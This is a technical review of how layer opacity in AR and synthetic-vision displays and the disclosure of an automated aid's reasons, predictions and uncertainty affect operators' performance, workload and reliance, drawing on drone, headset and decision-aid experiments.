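# Transparency in augmented reality and synthetic vision displays: effects on operator performance, workload and reliance

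## The displays, the two meanings of transparency, and how reliance is measured

Augmented reality (AR) lays computer graphics over a real scene, which the viewer sees either directly or in camera video. Synthetic vision is a picture of terrain and obstacles that software draws from a database and the vehicle's position, without a live camera. Pilots, remote operators of drones and robots, and airport tower controllers increasingly use one or both, often with an automated aid that marks objects or recommends actions. Designers must decide how much of the scene the graphics may cover and how much the aid should show about its reasons, plans and confidence. Researchers call both of these "transparency". Designers also need to know whether showing operators more helps them accept the aid's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Much of the evidence comes from simulations on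 ordinary screens, so it may not carry over to a headset or a cockpit.

### A drone operator's view

*Beyond Ender's Game* (Crane, Benasutti and colleagues, 2018) describes Fused Augmented Realities with Synthetic Vision (FAR/SV), a system for soldiers flying small reconnaissance drones that have gone out of sight. The company VR Rehab developed it with Old Dominion University, Lockheed Martin and a US Army research centre. When the operator zooms in with the drone's camera, objects on the ground appear in fine detail, but it becomes hard to tell where the camera is pointing, a problem that drone crews compare to looking through a straw. Zooming out brings back the roads and landmarks but loses the detail. FAR/SV keeps the zoomed live video in the middle of the view and surrounds it with a wide computer-generated view of the same landscape, lined up with the video. Military map symbols lie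 on top.

The software uses the drone's GPS position to fetch satellite images and geological data for the area, then builds a three-dimensional terrain model. As the drone moves, the software uses GPS and other sensor readings to update the viewpoint in the model. If the operator spots a sniper in the video and places a symbol there, the software attaches the symbol to a point in the terrain model, so that it reappears in the right place whenever the camera swings back. The symbol looks like part of the video to the operator, but how accurately it is placed depends on how well the model matches the drone's real position.

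The computed terrain always appears in clear weather, so when smoke or cloud blocks the camera, the operator can fade the video and steer by the terrain model. However, the model contains only what is in the database, so it doesn't show other aircraft or anything else that moves. The sharpest part of the picture can therefore omit a new danger. Operators also need to know at a glance which part is live. In the developers' early tests, with students flying simulated drones, a computed sky behind the terrain confused people, and the developers replaced it with plain black.

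Proaps, Leibner and Bliss (2019), in *Effects of Transparency Level, Controller Type, and Visual Degradation on Performance*, call FAR/SV a multi-layer display because the video, synthetic vision and AR graphics each occupy a separate layer. Synthetic vision and AR both predate FAR/SV. The US Air Force and NASA developed synthetic vision so that pilots could fly when they could not see outside. AR grew largely out of the head-up display, which overlays speed and altitude on the pilot's view ahead. Ruff, Lefebvre and colleagues (2007), in *'Picture-in-Picture' Augmentation of UAV Workstation Video Display*, report that surrounding drone video with synthetic terrain on a workstation screen shortened the search for landmarks in an earlier study.

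AR graphics can be fixed in place on the display, like a speed readout, or conformal, meaning that they move with the object they mark, like an outline around a runway. Conformal graphics save eye movements, and designers hope that they also reduce attentional tunnelling, in which a display element holds attention so long that the operator misses other important events.

### One word for two things

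Layer opacity is a property of the image. It is how strongly one layer hides the layer behind it, from 0% (invisible) to 100% (solid). In the usual method of blending, the software computes each point of the picture as

displayed colour = α × front layer + (1 − α) × layer behind,

where α is the opacity as a fraction. With the drone video in front at 30%, the video supplies three tenths of the colour and the terrain model seven tenths. Proaps and colleagues, who had students mark objects from a simulated drone on a laptop at several such settings, use "transparency" for this property.

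Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define automation transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand an automated agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. A display can be highly transparent in this sense even if every layer in it is visually opaque.

An opaque layer in the FAR/SV sense covers more of the screen, but a display that is opaque about its automation can have less on it. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared a "transparent" with an "opaque" display on a desktop simulation of cockpit tasks. The transparent display had a panel, missing from the opaque one, that showed an estimate of the pilot's workload and the thresholds at which the automation would take over a task or hand it back.

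In their review of experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) distinguish "seeing-through" from "seeing-into" transparency. Engineers also call a system transparent in the seeing-through sense, as when the link to a remote robot arm is so fast and immersive that the operator may forget there is any machinery in between. Seeing into an aid requires the operator to notice it and be able to inspect what it is doing. In this report, automation transparency always means seeing-into.

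The two main senses of transparency can also conflict, because an explanation drawn on the video can cover what the operator needs to see. Suppose the aid draws a box around a truck. A label giving its reasons takes up room beside the box, a percentage takes up more, and a set of predicted paths covers the road ahead. All of these cover the part of the video that the operator would have to inspect to check whether the object is a truck.

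Designers can reduce how much the disclosed information obscures the scene by moving it to the edge of the view or making the graphics semi-transparent, but both methods have drawbacks. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes four versions of an AR interface for robot teams: one shows no such information, one shows it directly on the robots in the centre of the view, one puts it in panels at the boundary, and one mixes the two placements. Panels at the boundary leave the scene clear, but operators have to look back and forth between the panels and the scene and work out which robot a panel refers to. Proaps and colleagues warn that semi-transparent overlays can disturb depth perception and make foreground and background harder to tell apart.

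Encoding the information in existing symbols adds less to the display. Chen and colleagues discuss a proposal in which the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it could reach a target, and the icon's opacity shows how well its equipment suits the mission. This uses layer opacity to provide automation transparency. Operators need to know the convention, because elsewhere in the same work greater opacity represents greater uncertainty.

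### What an aid can disclose

Chen and colleagues' situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which many later experiments have adopted, sorts disclosure into levels. Its structure comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides situation awareness into perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and anticipating what comes next. SAT applies this division to the aid and lists what an interface must show for the operator to understand the aid.

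Suppose the drone's aid recommends leaving the planned route to inspect a vehicle near a bridge. At level 1, the display shows the aid's current actions and proposal: its current goal, the drone's fuel and speed, and the new route as a dashed line. (In one prototype described by Chen and colleagues, the line turns solid once the operator confirms the plan.) Level 2 adds the reasons for the recommendation. The display shades a no-fly zone that the route avoids, marks a stretch where hills would cut the radio link, and indicates that a second drone is closer but carries the wrong sensor. Level 3 adds the aid's predictions and their uncertainty, for instance the arrival time, the fuel left afterwards, a 70% chance that the vehicle will still be there, and a margin around the route that widens where the forecast is poor.

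Each level gives the operator a different reason to reject the aid's plan. From level 1 alone, the operator can notice that the aid is pursuing the wrong goal. Level 2 shows the plan's premises, so an operator who knows that the no-fly zone was lifted an hour ago can see that the plan wrongly assumes it is still in force. Level 3 states the plan's chance of success, and a low chance can justify doubt even when the operator knows of no particular error. The stated chance must be well founded, because a false 95% would persuade operators to accept plans they ought to question.

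Chen and colleagues say that transparency need not be cumulative, despite the numbered levels. An operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its likely outcome. The levels also overlap, since Chen and colleagues list the aid's past performance both among the reasons at level 2 and among the limitations at level 3. Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used SAT. An earlier review that they summarise found that researchers assigned information to the levels in different ways, so two experiments that both report on "level 3" may have displayed quite different information.

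### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Disclosure could raise it by giving operators more to read, or lower it by showing them what the aid is doing so that they need not work it out. Van de Merwe and colleagues set out both arguments and suggest that display design may determine whether workload rises or falls.

The most common instrument for measuring workload is a questionnaire, NASA-TLX. After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each on a 100-point scale in the version that Vogl and colleagues used, and the researcher averages the ratings. The questionnaire takes too long to fill in during a task, so operators have to rely on memory. Vogl and colleagues therefore also asked their participants, 24 Army aviators, for a single workload rating from 1 to 10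 every thirty seconds. They also recorded heart activity and pupil size. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light. Because an extra panel changes the brightness of the screen, the researchers took resting measurements with both displays.

These measures can disagree. Average NASA-TLX scores in that experiment were between 59.9 and 62.2 in all four conditions. Pupils widened by 5 to 6% over the resting level with the extra panel and by 8 to 10% without it, which taken alone would suggest less effort with the panel. Yet Vogl and colleagues concluded from a combined analysis of ten measures, several of them task scores, that the panel raised workload. When an experiment reports that a display "increased workload", it helps to know which measure changed.

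The standard objective measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screen and asks the operator questions. Vogl and colleagues asked, for example, which warning lights were on (perception), which tasks the automation had handled in the last round (comprehension) and how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt (projection). The software scored the answers against the actual state of the simulation. An easier method is to have operators rate their own awareness afterwards, as in the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), but an operator who missed an event does not know that it happened.

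Eye tracking doesn't interrupt the operator or rely on self-report, but researchers still have to interpret the gaze. Vogl and colleagues counted frequent returns of the eyes to the tracking and fuel-management tasks as a sign of good situation awareness, and long looks at a task under automatic control as a sign of low trust. If a pilot kept checking the fuel while the automation managed it, the same glances could count as signs of both good situation awareness and low trust.

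### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

In *Trust in automation* (2004), an influential review, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is what the operator does. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because intentions and circumstances come between the two. An operator may trust an autopilot but fly by hand because engaging it takes too long, or may follow advice they doubt because they have no time to check it.

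Operators can over-rely on an aid by accepting wrong advice or under-rely on it by rejecting right advice. Older work calls these misuse and disuse. As an example of over-reliance, Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and which drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills under-relied on automation when they refused automated controllers that could have helped them. Some authors use "reliance" only for doing nothing when no alarm sounds, and "compliance" for acting when one does. Here, reliance covers whatever the operator does with the aid's advice.

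Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits what the automation can do.

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability. Trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.
- Resolution is how finely trust tells levels of capability apart. If the drone's aid identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time at noon and 60% at dusk, and the operator's trust slips only from 80 to 75 on a 100-point scale, resolution is poor.
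- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part or moment. An operator with high functional specificity may trust the route planner and doubt the vehicle detector. One with high temporal specificity trusts the detector less when fog comes in and more again when it clears.

A more transparent aid should therefore not always be trusted more. Chen and colleagues state that trust ought to fall if the added information shows that the aid is unreliable. Higher trust ratings alone are not evidence that transparency helped. Researchers also need to know whether the aid deserved the extra trust and whether people then made better decisions.

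### Three operators and one aid

To judge those decisions, Chen and colleagues adapt signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer tells signals from noise. Accepting right advice is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. They add a fifth case, in which the operator rightly rejects the advice but then makes another wrong choice. The example below leaves out that case by assuming that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right choice, as it would if the operator only had to decide whether a vehicle is hostile.

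Let the aid be right in 75 cases out of 100. Three operators use it.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 75) | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Correct outcomes (of 100) | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Correct outcomes are the right recommendations that the operator accepted plus the wrong ones that the operator rejected, so A has 70 + 5 = 75, B has 70 + 15 = 85 and C has 55 + 20 = 75. A accepts four fifths of the aid's errors, while C rejects most of the errors but also rejects 20 good recommendations. Someone who accepted everything without looking would also score 75, so by this measure neither A nor C improves on the aid alone. Total accuracy does not distinguish any of these three ways of responding to the aid.

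The sensitivity measure is

d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. Operator A accepted 93.3% of the right advice (z = 1.50) and 80% of the wrong advice (z = 0.84), which gives a d′ of 1.50 − 0.84, or about 0.7. Operator B accepted the same share of the right advice but only 40% of the wrong advice (z = −0.25), which gives 1.50 + 0.25, or about 1.8. Operator C accepted 73.3% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, which gives 0.62 + 0.84, or about 1.5. An operator who accepted right and wrong advice equally often would have a d′ of zero.

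C is much better than A at telling good advice from bad, but loses that advantage by rejecting advice too readily. C may need only to learn how often the aid is right, while A needs a way to recognise when it is wrong. The value of d′ alone does not determine which operator is preferable. If accepting a wrong recommendation means firing on a civilian car and rejecting a right one means a second look, C is the safest operator, despite B's higher score. Reports should therefore give the two acceptance rates alongside d′.

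A trust rating is even less informative. Suppose all three operators, asked afterwards how far they trust the aid, answer 75 out of 100. Their ratings match the aid's record exactly, so their trust is perfectly calibrated on average. But a researcher cannot tell from one number for a whole session which recommendations they accepted. An operator with that rating who accepted 75 of the 100 recommendations at random would, on average, accept about 56 right ones and 19 wrong ones, get 62 or 63 outcomes correct, and have a d′ of zero. To measure calibration of reliance, meaning how well acceptance follows whether the advice is right, a researcher must record decisions case by case and separate the right advice from the wrong.

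The measure also has weaknesses. It assumes that the evidence for right and for wrong advice forms two bell curves of equal width, and it has no finite value if an operator accepts all or none of either kind, so researchers have to apply a correction. It also needs plenty of wrong advice to give a stable estimate. If operator A had rejected one more of the 25 wrong recommendations, d′ would have risen from 0.66 to 0.80. Good automation seldom fails, so experiments that copy this include few wrong recommendations. In the driving-simulator study *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues had the automation fail only once for each driver, which they still considered more often than is realistic. A single failure shows how a driver copes with it, but isn't enough to estimate how often that driver would accept wrong advice.

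## How opaque each display layer should be

An operator can check an aid's advice against the scene only if the scene is visible. On a multi-layer display, the scene's visibility depends on the opacity of each layer, and making one layer easier to see usually makes another fainter.

### Blending video with terrain

When software lays camera video over computed terrain, the camera layer's opacity, α, is the video's share of each pixel, and the terrain supplies the rest. An ordinary screen has 256 grey levels, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose a truck in the video is 40 levels brighter than the road around it. At 30% opacity the difference shrinks to 0.3 × 40 = 12 levels, and at 70% it is 28. A field boundary that stands out by 40 levels in the terrain model fades as the camera layer becomes more opaque, from 28 levels at 30% to 12 at 70%.

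| Camera opacity | Truck in the video (grey levels) | Field boundary in the terrain (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 |
| 30% | 12 | 28 |
| 70% | 28 | 12 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 |

At 30% video opacity, the truck is faint and harder to pick out from terrain detail that is more than twice as strong. Fading the video doesn't fix a bad picture either. Mud on the lens is part of the camera layer, so lowering the opacity weakens the mud and the truck by the same factor. Where mud hides the truck completely, fading the video reveals only the terrain model, which doesn't include the truck.

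### Headsets that can only add light

An AR system that works on camera video can overwrite any part of the picture, but an optical see-through headset cannot, as Gabbard, Swan and Zarger (2019) explain in *Color Blending in Outdoor Optical See-through AR*. The headset's wearer looks at the real scene through a clear lens, and a small display adds light to it. The display cannot darken the scene, so a black graphic is invisible.

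The contrast between a symbol and its surroundings is therefore

(scene + symbol) / scene.

Grey pavement has a luminance of roughly 1,000 candelas per square metre (cd/m²) under cloud and 10,000 cd/m² in full sun. A symbol that adds 200 cd/m² is faint but visible under cloud, where its contrast ratio with the pavement is 1.2 to 1, and almost invisible in full sun, where the ratio is 1.02 to 1.

On a headset, 100% opacity makes the graphic as bright as the display allows, but the pavement still shows through. At 30%, if the light scales with α, the symbol adds only 60 cd/m² and its ratio over the clouded pavement drops to 1.06. A dark visor outside the lens can restore contrast. If it passes a tenth of the light, the sunlit pavement drops to 1,000 cd/m² and the ratio at 100% opacity rises to 1.2, but the visor also darkens the operator's view of everything outside.

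The background also changes a symbol's colour, which matters when colour carries meaning, such as red for hostile. Gabbard and colleagues put a light meter behind a headset's optics and measured 27 display colours over materials such as brick, pavement, sand and leaves. They found that blending with the background reduces the range of colours a designer can use, and warn that it can alter what a colour-coded symbol appears to mean.

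### The FAR/SV experiments

Proaps and colleagues ran two small studies of the FAR/SV drone display, both on a computer screen. In the fixed-opacity study, seven students each completed seven scenarios with an Xbox controller. A simulated drone flew a preset path over a city. At each of three waypoints, the student paused it, searched the area with the camera and placed a military symbol on what they found. Six scenarios combined a camera-layer opacity of 30%, 70% or 100% with low or high video degradation, and the seventh had no camera picture (0%). Low degradation added horizontal lines across the video and removed half its colour. High degradation removed all the colour and spattered mud over 70% of the picture.

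Students placed markers about equally fast at every opacity, though they were slowest at 70% with high degradation. High degradation slowed them overall, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten (p = .099). They also rated the display on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question form scored from 0 to 100, where 68 is about average. Ratings were highest with no camera picture and, oddly, higher under high degradation (78.5) than under low (70.5). Proaps and colleagues suggest that people may trust a system more when they can see that the imagery is hard to read, but with seven raters the difference may be due to chance.

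The other study compared speech, a mouse and an Xbox controller for placing markers. Ten different students took part, again under low and high degradation, and could set the opacity as they liked. Placing a marker took an average of 28.2 seconds with speech, 14.2 with the mouse and 10.2 with the Xbox controller. Speech was slower partly because the software failed to recognise some commands. Usability averaged 73.75 for the mouse and Xbox controller and 60.83 for speech.

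Several of Proaps and colleagues' conclusions go beyond these results. In the abstract, they call 30% opacity the fastest setting in both studies, but they report no difference between levels in the fixed-opacity study, and the controller study had no fixed levels to compare. They also conclude that transparency and controller type interact, though they acknowledge having too few participants to test directly for an interaction between controller and visual conditions. More participants would not have allowed them to test for an interaction between opacity and controller, because neither study varied both.

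The researchers also conclude that adjusting the opacity is very disruptive, because Xbox users took 5 to 10 seconds per marker with fixed opacity and 10 to 17 when they could adjust it. But those figures come from different people in different studies, and the reported average of 10.2 seconds is near the bottom of the slower range. A fair test would have the same people do the same task with both fixed and adjustable opacity.

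A more basic problem is that the study timed only the labeling. The clock started when the student opened the marker menu and stopped when the menu closed, so a student who took a minute to find a vehicle and six seconds to label it was recorded as taking six seconds. Opacity ought to matter most during the untimed search. The study also didn't measure whether students put the markers in the right place or how much mental effort the task took.

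The task may also have made the terrain layer seem more useful than it would be in the field. The experimenters put the objects on the synthetic terrain, and students still placed markers when they had no camera picture. In the field, an operator at 0% could not see a person or vehicle that had just arrived, and so could not mark it. The studies also provide no evidence about reliance, because no automated aid gave advice or disclosed anything.

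The most useful result is that the ten students, when free to choose, mostly set the camera to 0% or 100%. They searched in the solid video, then faded it out to place the marker on the terrain. Proaps and colleagues do not report how often the students chose each setting, but the pattern makes sense. Searching needs detail that only the camera has, while placing a marker needs a clear view of the terrain model, because FAR/SV attaches markers to it. A student who does one task after the other gains little from a mixture that weakens both layers.

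Pausing the drone made this strategy safe, because nothing could happen in the video while the student worked on the terrain. Proaps and colleagues recommend that the software switch automatically between 0% and 100% according to the task. They did not test this, and in flight, automatic switching would hide the live video while the operator placed a marker.

### Semi-transparent menus and palettes

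Studies of office software have larger samples and better timing data, but their layers were menus and pictures on a desktop screen. They report transparency rather than opacity, so a 75% transparent palette is 25% opaque.

In *Transparent Layered User Interfaces*, Harrison, Ishii and colleagues (1995) used the Stroop test, in which people name a colour while trying to ignore a word that may name a different one. Sixteen students saw the word through a coloured patch. On one day they named the patch's colour, and on another they read the word behind it. With the patch at 95% opacity, the word barely interfered with naming the colour, but students failed to read it in about 15% of trials. At 80% they read every word easily, but the interference was statistically as strong as at any lower opacity. At 90% they could read most words, and the interference was in between. The useful range was narrow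 because a back layer clear enough to read was usually clear enough to distract. Harrison and colleagues chose the Stroop test as a worst case because people can hardly help reading a word, so drone video and terrain should interfere less directly.

The content of the layers mattered as much as their opacity. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Transparent User Interface Tools and Information Content*, Harrison, Kurtenbach and Vicente (1995) had 14 students find an icon on a 12-icon palette laid over pages of text, wire-frame drawings or solid images. Each student did 576 trials, split equally between palettes at 100%, 50%, 25% and 10% opacity, and could press a button to report that the icon was invisible. They never pressed it at 100% opacity, but did in 1% of trials at 50%, 17% at 25% and 55% at 10%. Nearly all the failures at 10% occurred over text and wire-frame drawings. Over solid images,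 students were about as fast at 25% opacity as at 100%, whereas over text any loss of opacity slowed them. A satellite picture of a town is full of edges, so it probably behaves more like the wire frames.

A designer can fade some parts of a layer more than others. Harrison and Vicente (1996), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Transparent Menu Usage*, kept the letters of a text menu solid and faded only the surface around them. Ten students marked 1% of trials illegible, even though some menus had no visible surface. In half the menus, each letter also had a thin outline in black or white, whichever contrasted more with the letter. With outlines, students never reported an illegible item, and they worked about as fast at 10% or 25% surface opacity as they did with plain letters at 50%. Several disliked the look and said they would prefer a 50% surface. For a drone display, this suggests keeping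 symbols solid and outlined while fading any panel behind them, so that the video stays visible between the symbols.

Opacity can also change with what the user is doing. Gutwin, Dyck and Fedak (2003), in *The Effects of Dynamic Transparency on Targeting Performance*, tested targets and tool palettes that stayed faint until the mouse cursor came near and then turned solid. Ten people clicked on targets with a resting opacity of 100%, 25%, 10% or 0%. At 25% they were typically 5 to 8% slower than with solid targets. With invisible targets they were about 8% slower if the targets faded in gradually as the cursor approached. Error rates did not change. However, the participants knew where the targets were, and Gutwin and colleagues caution that high transparency may work badly when users have to search, as a drone operator does.

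In this experiment, Gutwin and colleagues timed clicks on the front layer and did not test how well people saw the background. Proaps and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that a front layer of more than 50% opacity makes objects behind it significantly harder to see. The palette and menu experiments did not test how well people saw the background either, so they show how far a designer can fade a tool before it becomes hard to use, but not how much the user gains by seeing behind it.

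### Opacity in an optical headset

The same limit affects an experiment on AR for astronauts. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Parameter Optimization of Augmented Reality Display Interfaces for Lunar Extravehicular Activities*, lit a sandbox of dark volcanic sand and boulders with a 2,000-watt xenon lamp to imitate the low sun and long shadows of the Moon's south pole. Fifty aerospace students wore a Microsoft HoloLens 2, an optical see-through headset, behind a simulated helmet visor that passed about 10% of the light. In one task they grasped 18 virtual spheres as each lit up, and in the other they dragged virtual cubes into 27 slots. The graphics had an α of 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 or 0.35.

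Students were fastest at opacities (α) of 1.00 and 0.75, with no significant difference between the two, and slower at 0.50 and 0.35. Opacity mattered more for the cubes, which needed finer placement. Ratings of mental effort followed the same pattern and were highest at 0.35. Students found the graphics most pleasant at 1.00. Jiang and colleagues recommend an α of at least 0.75 for use on the Moon.

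The result is consistent with how these displays add light to the scene. Behind a visor that transmits 10% of light, a 200 cd/m² graphic over a 10,000 cd/m² surface has a contrast of 1.2 to 1 at full strength but only about 1.07 to 1 at an α of 0.35. However, the students handled only virtual objects. They stood still, and no task required them to notice a rock, a shadow or a colleague behind the graphics. Solid graphics will do better in an experiment that tests only how well people see the graphics. The recommendation is sound for virtual controls in glare, but the experiment does not show how much of the view an overlay may cover when the wearer also has to watch the ground.

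Participants in *Impact of Target and Tool Visualization on Depth Perception and Usability* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) did need to see something real. Ten people wearing a HoloLens 2 first reached for the centre of a virtual ball 25 to 40 cm away. They typically overshot by 32 mm when the ball had 50% opacity and by 21 mm when it was at the headset's maximum opacity. The FAR/SV studies did not measure this kind of placement error, though they involved distances across a landscape rather than at arm's length.

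The participants then touched a dot on a virtual skull with the tip of a real probe. In one condition, the headset tracked the probe and left a gap in the skull's image wherever the probe was in front, so the probe showed through. In another, the headset did not track the probe and drew the skull over it.

| Condition | Typical error, solid skull | Typical error, 50% skull | Workload (NASA-TLX), solid skull | Workload, 50% skull |
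|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real probe visible through a gap | 5 mm | 6 mm | 25 | 28 |
| Probe not tracked | 12 mm | 10 mm | 60 | 55 |

Making the skull more transparent helped slightly when it would have hidden the probe, and hurt slightly when the probe was already visible. These differences of 1 or 2 mm are weak evidence because there were only ten participants. Tracking the probe had a much larger effect than changing opacity, halving both the error and the workload. When the software can identify which real object matters, leaving a gap in the layer for that object works better than making the whole layer fainter.

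### Why no single best opacity follows

Harrison, Kurtenbach and Vicente sketch the choice as two performance curves, one for each layer. As the front layer becomes more opaque, people get better at using it and worse at using what lies behind it. The best compromise is near the point where the curves cross, which depends on the task and the images.

Suppose an operator needs a difference of at least 10 grey levels to recognise the truck or the field boundary, ignoring any interference between the layers. Camera opacity must then be at least 25% for the truck and at most 75% for the boundary, so any setting within that range works for both. If the operator needs 25 levels, because the objects are small or the background is cluttered, the opacity must be at least 62.5% for the truck and at most 37.5% for the boundary. No single setting meets both limits, so the operator has to switch between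 layers, as the students using FAR/SV did.

Poor visibility can call for either more or less camera opacity. If haze halves the truck's contrast to 20 levels, an operator who needs 10 levels to see it must raise the camera opacity to at least 50%. If smoke then hides the truck entirely, the video no longer helps the operator find it, and fading it out makes the terrain layer clearer. A rule that fades the video whenever the picture gets worse would be wrong in the haze, because the operator could still find the truck. Pilots face a similar choice when a cockpit display combines sensor images with computed terrain.

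Operators can miss events in either layer even when the opacity setting keeps both legible. Harrison, Ishii and colleagues recount experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which people watched two films superimposed on one screen, such as a hand-slapping game and a ball-tossing game. They followed one game easily but missed bizarre events in the other, even when these appeared right where they were looking. An operator absorbed in the terrain layer could similarly miss a vehicle in the video, whatever the opacity.

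## Showing an automated aid's reasons, predictions and uncertainty

Most experiments that increase automation transparency in steps use ordinary operator screens, with a map or process diagram in one window and the aid's messages in another. Operators have to read the messages, but the messages don't cover the scene. The results are therefore a baseline for AR, where the same information also takes up part of the view.

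### What disclosure saves and what it costs

An operator who receives a recommendation without reasons can either accept it unchecked or check it themselves. Suppose an aid proposes sending the second of three drones to search a valley. To check the choice, the operator has to look up each drone's distance, fuel and sensors, and remember the figures while comparing them. A display that shows the comparison saves that work but gives the operator more to read. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the lighter load on memory can make up for the extra reading.

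Extra information takes time to read. Helldin and colleagues (2014) found that fighter pilots decided more slowly when an aid gave them more information. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment in which participants accepted or rejected advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. More transparency made their decisions more accurate, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit. If the extra information took eight seconds to read, an operator would have 17 seconds left to check it against the map under the longer limit but only four under the shorter one.

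A stated reason can make bad advice more convincing. A predicted fuel reserve of 18% looks precise even if the aid calculated it from yesterday's wind. The operator can catch the mistake more easily if the display also shows the wind speed.

Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, tested the effect of showing people the raw data behind an automated forecast. In two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people decided whether to close a school because of expected snow. Some saw only the forecast, and others also saw the raw data. In the first experiment, the forecast was sometimes wrong because weather is unpredictable, and the raw data agreed with the wrong forecast. In the second, the errors were software miscalculations, which the raw data could reveal. Short found only trends towards a benefit from the data, mainly when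 the forecast was right 70% of the time rather than 90%. Participants reported high trust in the forecasts with or without the data.

Transparency may also lead people to check an aid's proposals less. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, airline pilots on the ground judged an aid's proposals for diverting aircraft to other landing sites. The pilots did less to verify the proposals when the aid was more transparent. Perhaps the display made further checking unnecessary, or perhaps the pilots accepted the aid's reasons without questioning them. To find out which, researchers have to look at what operators do when a proposal is wrong.

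### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had participants defend a base with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an aid recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. The lowest level of transparency gave basic information about the plans. The middle level added the aid's reasons, and the highest added its predictions and their uncertainty. Each participant completed eight missions at each level. The aid's first choice was wrong in three of those eight because the aid lacked outside information such as the commander's intent.

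Participants made more correct choices as transparency rose. They also trusted the aid more, found it easier to use and took no longer to respond. Neither questionnaires nor eye tracking showed an increase in workload.

Someone who always took the aid's first choice would have been right in only 62.5% of missions, so careful checking could have improved accuracy considerably. Showing the aid's reasons could also help participants spot this kind of error, because they knew things that those reasons left out.

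*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) used a similar base-defence task. The first display was a map with the vehicles' positions and proposed routes. The second also explained the aid's reasoning, and the third added the uncertainties in its plans. More transparency again improved performance, and participants' trust matched the aid's quality more closely.

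Transparency may help less when an aid is more reliable, and aids in the field are usually right more often than the one in Mercado's experiment. Short describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2024) in which an aid's advice on unmanned vehicles was right either 65% or 90% of the time. More transparency improved accuracy and reduced under-reliance at 65%, but not at 90%. An operator who accepts all the advice from the 90% aid is already right 90% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. The pattern is not settled, however. Short also cites Hussein and colleagues (2020), who compared aids that were right 70% and 90% of the time and found no sign that the benefit of transparency depended on reliability.

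*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes an experiment in which higher transparency made participants more accurate and improved decision times and ratings of workload and trust. When participants' trust was inappropriate, some of them received a message instructing them to take their time and check the display carefully, but it did not make them more accurate.

### Reasons and complacency

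In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether seeing an aid's reasons stops people from approving bad advice out of complacency. Sixty young adults used a desktop simulator to guide a three-vehicle convoy through a town while watching camera feeds for threats and answering a commander's questions. An aid called RoboLeader proposed a detour whenever the convoy neared a possible hazard on its route. Each participant received 18 proposals over three missions, six of them wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones from the commander's messages, which reported whether a hazard was real or had cleared.

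Each participant used one of three displays. The first showed only the proposal. The second added the reason for it, and the third also showed how old the underlying information was, such as one, four or six hours.

| RoboLeader's display | Wrong proposals accepted, on average (of 6) | Participants who accepted no wrong proposals (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 3.25 | 2 |
| Proposal and reason | 1.14 | 9 |
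| Proposal, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 6 |

Showing the aid's reason for its advice reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 54% to 19%. Also showing the age of the information raised acceptance to 44%, a statistically significant increase.

Wright and colleagues attributed the rise partly to information overload, which they had predicted, and partly to the ambiguity of a report's age. Ambiguity fits better, because an age is only a few words and is unlikely to overload anyone. A participant who learns that a report of fog is six hours old has to guess whether the fog has lifted. Participants could already learn this from the commander's message, so the age gave them more to think about without helping them decide.

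In a second experiment, the map showed hazards on the proposed detour as well as on the original route. Participants could now compare the routes themselves, and RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency. Showing the age of the information was again associated with worse performance. It was also associated with shorter decision times, which Wright and colleagues take as a sign that people thought less before answering. Individual differences mattered more than in the first experiment. Reasons seem to help most when they give operators information they cannot easily get elsewhere.

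The set-up probably hid some of the disadvantages of spending time reading. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a proposal, but the simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it. In the first experiment, average decision times for the wrong proposals did not differ significantly between displays. A real convoy would keep moving while its commander read, so longer reading would leave less time to watch the cameras.

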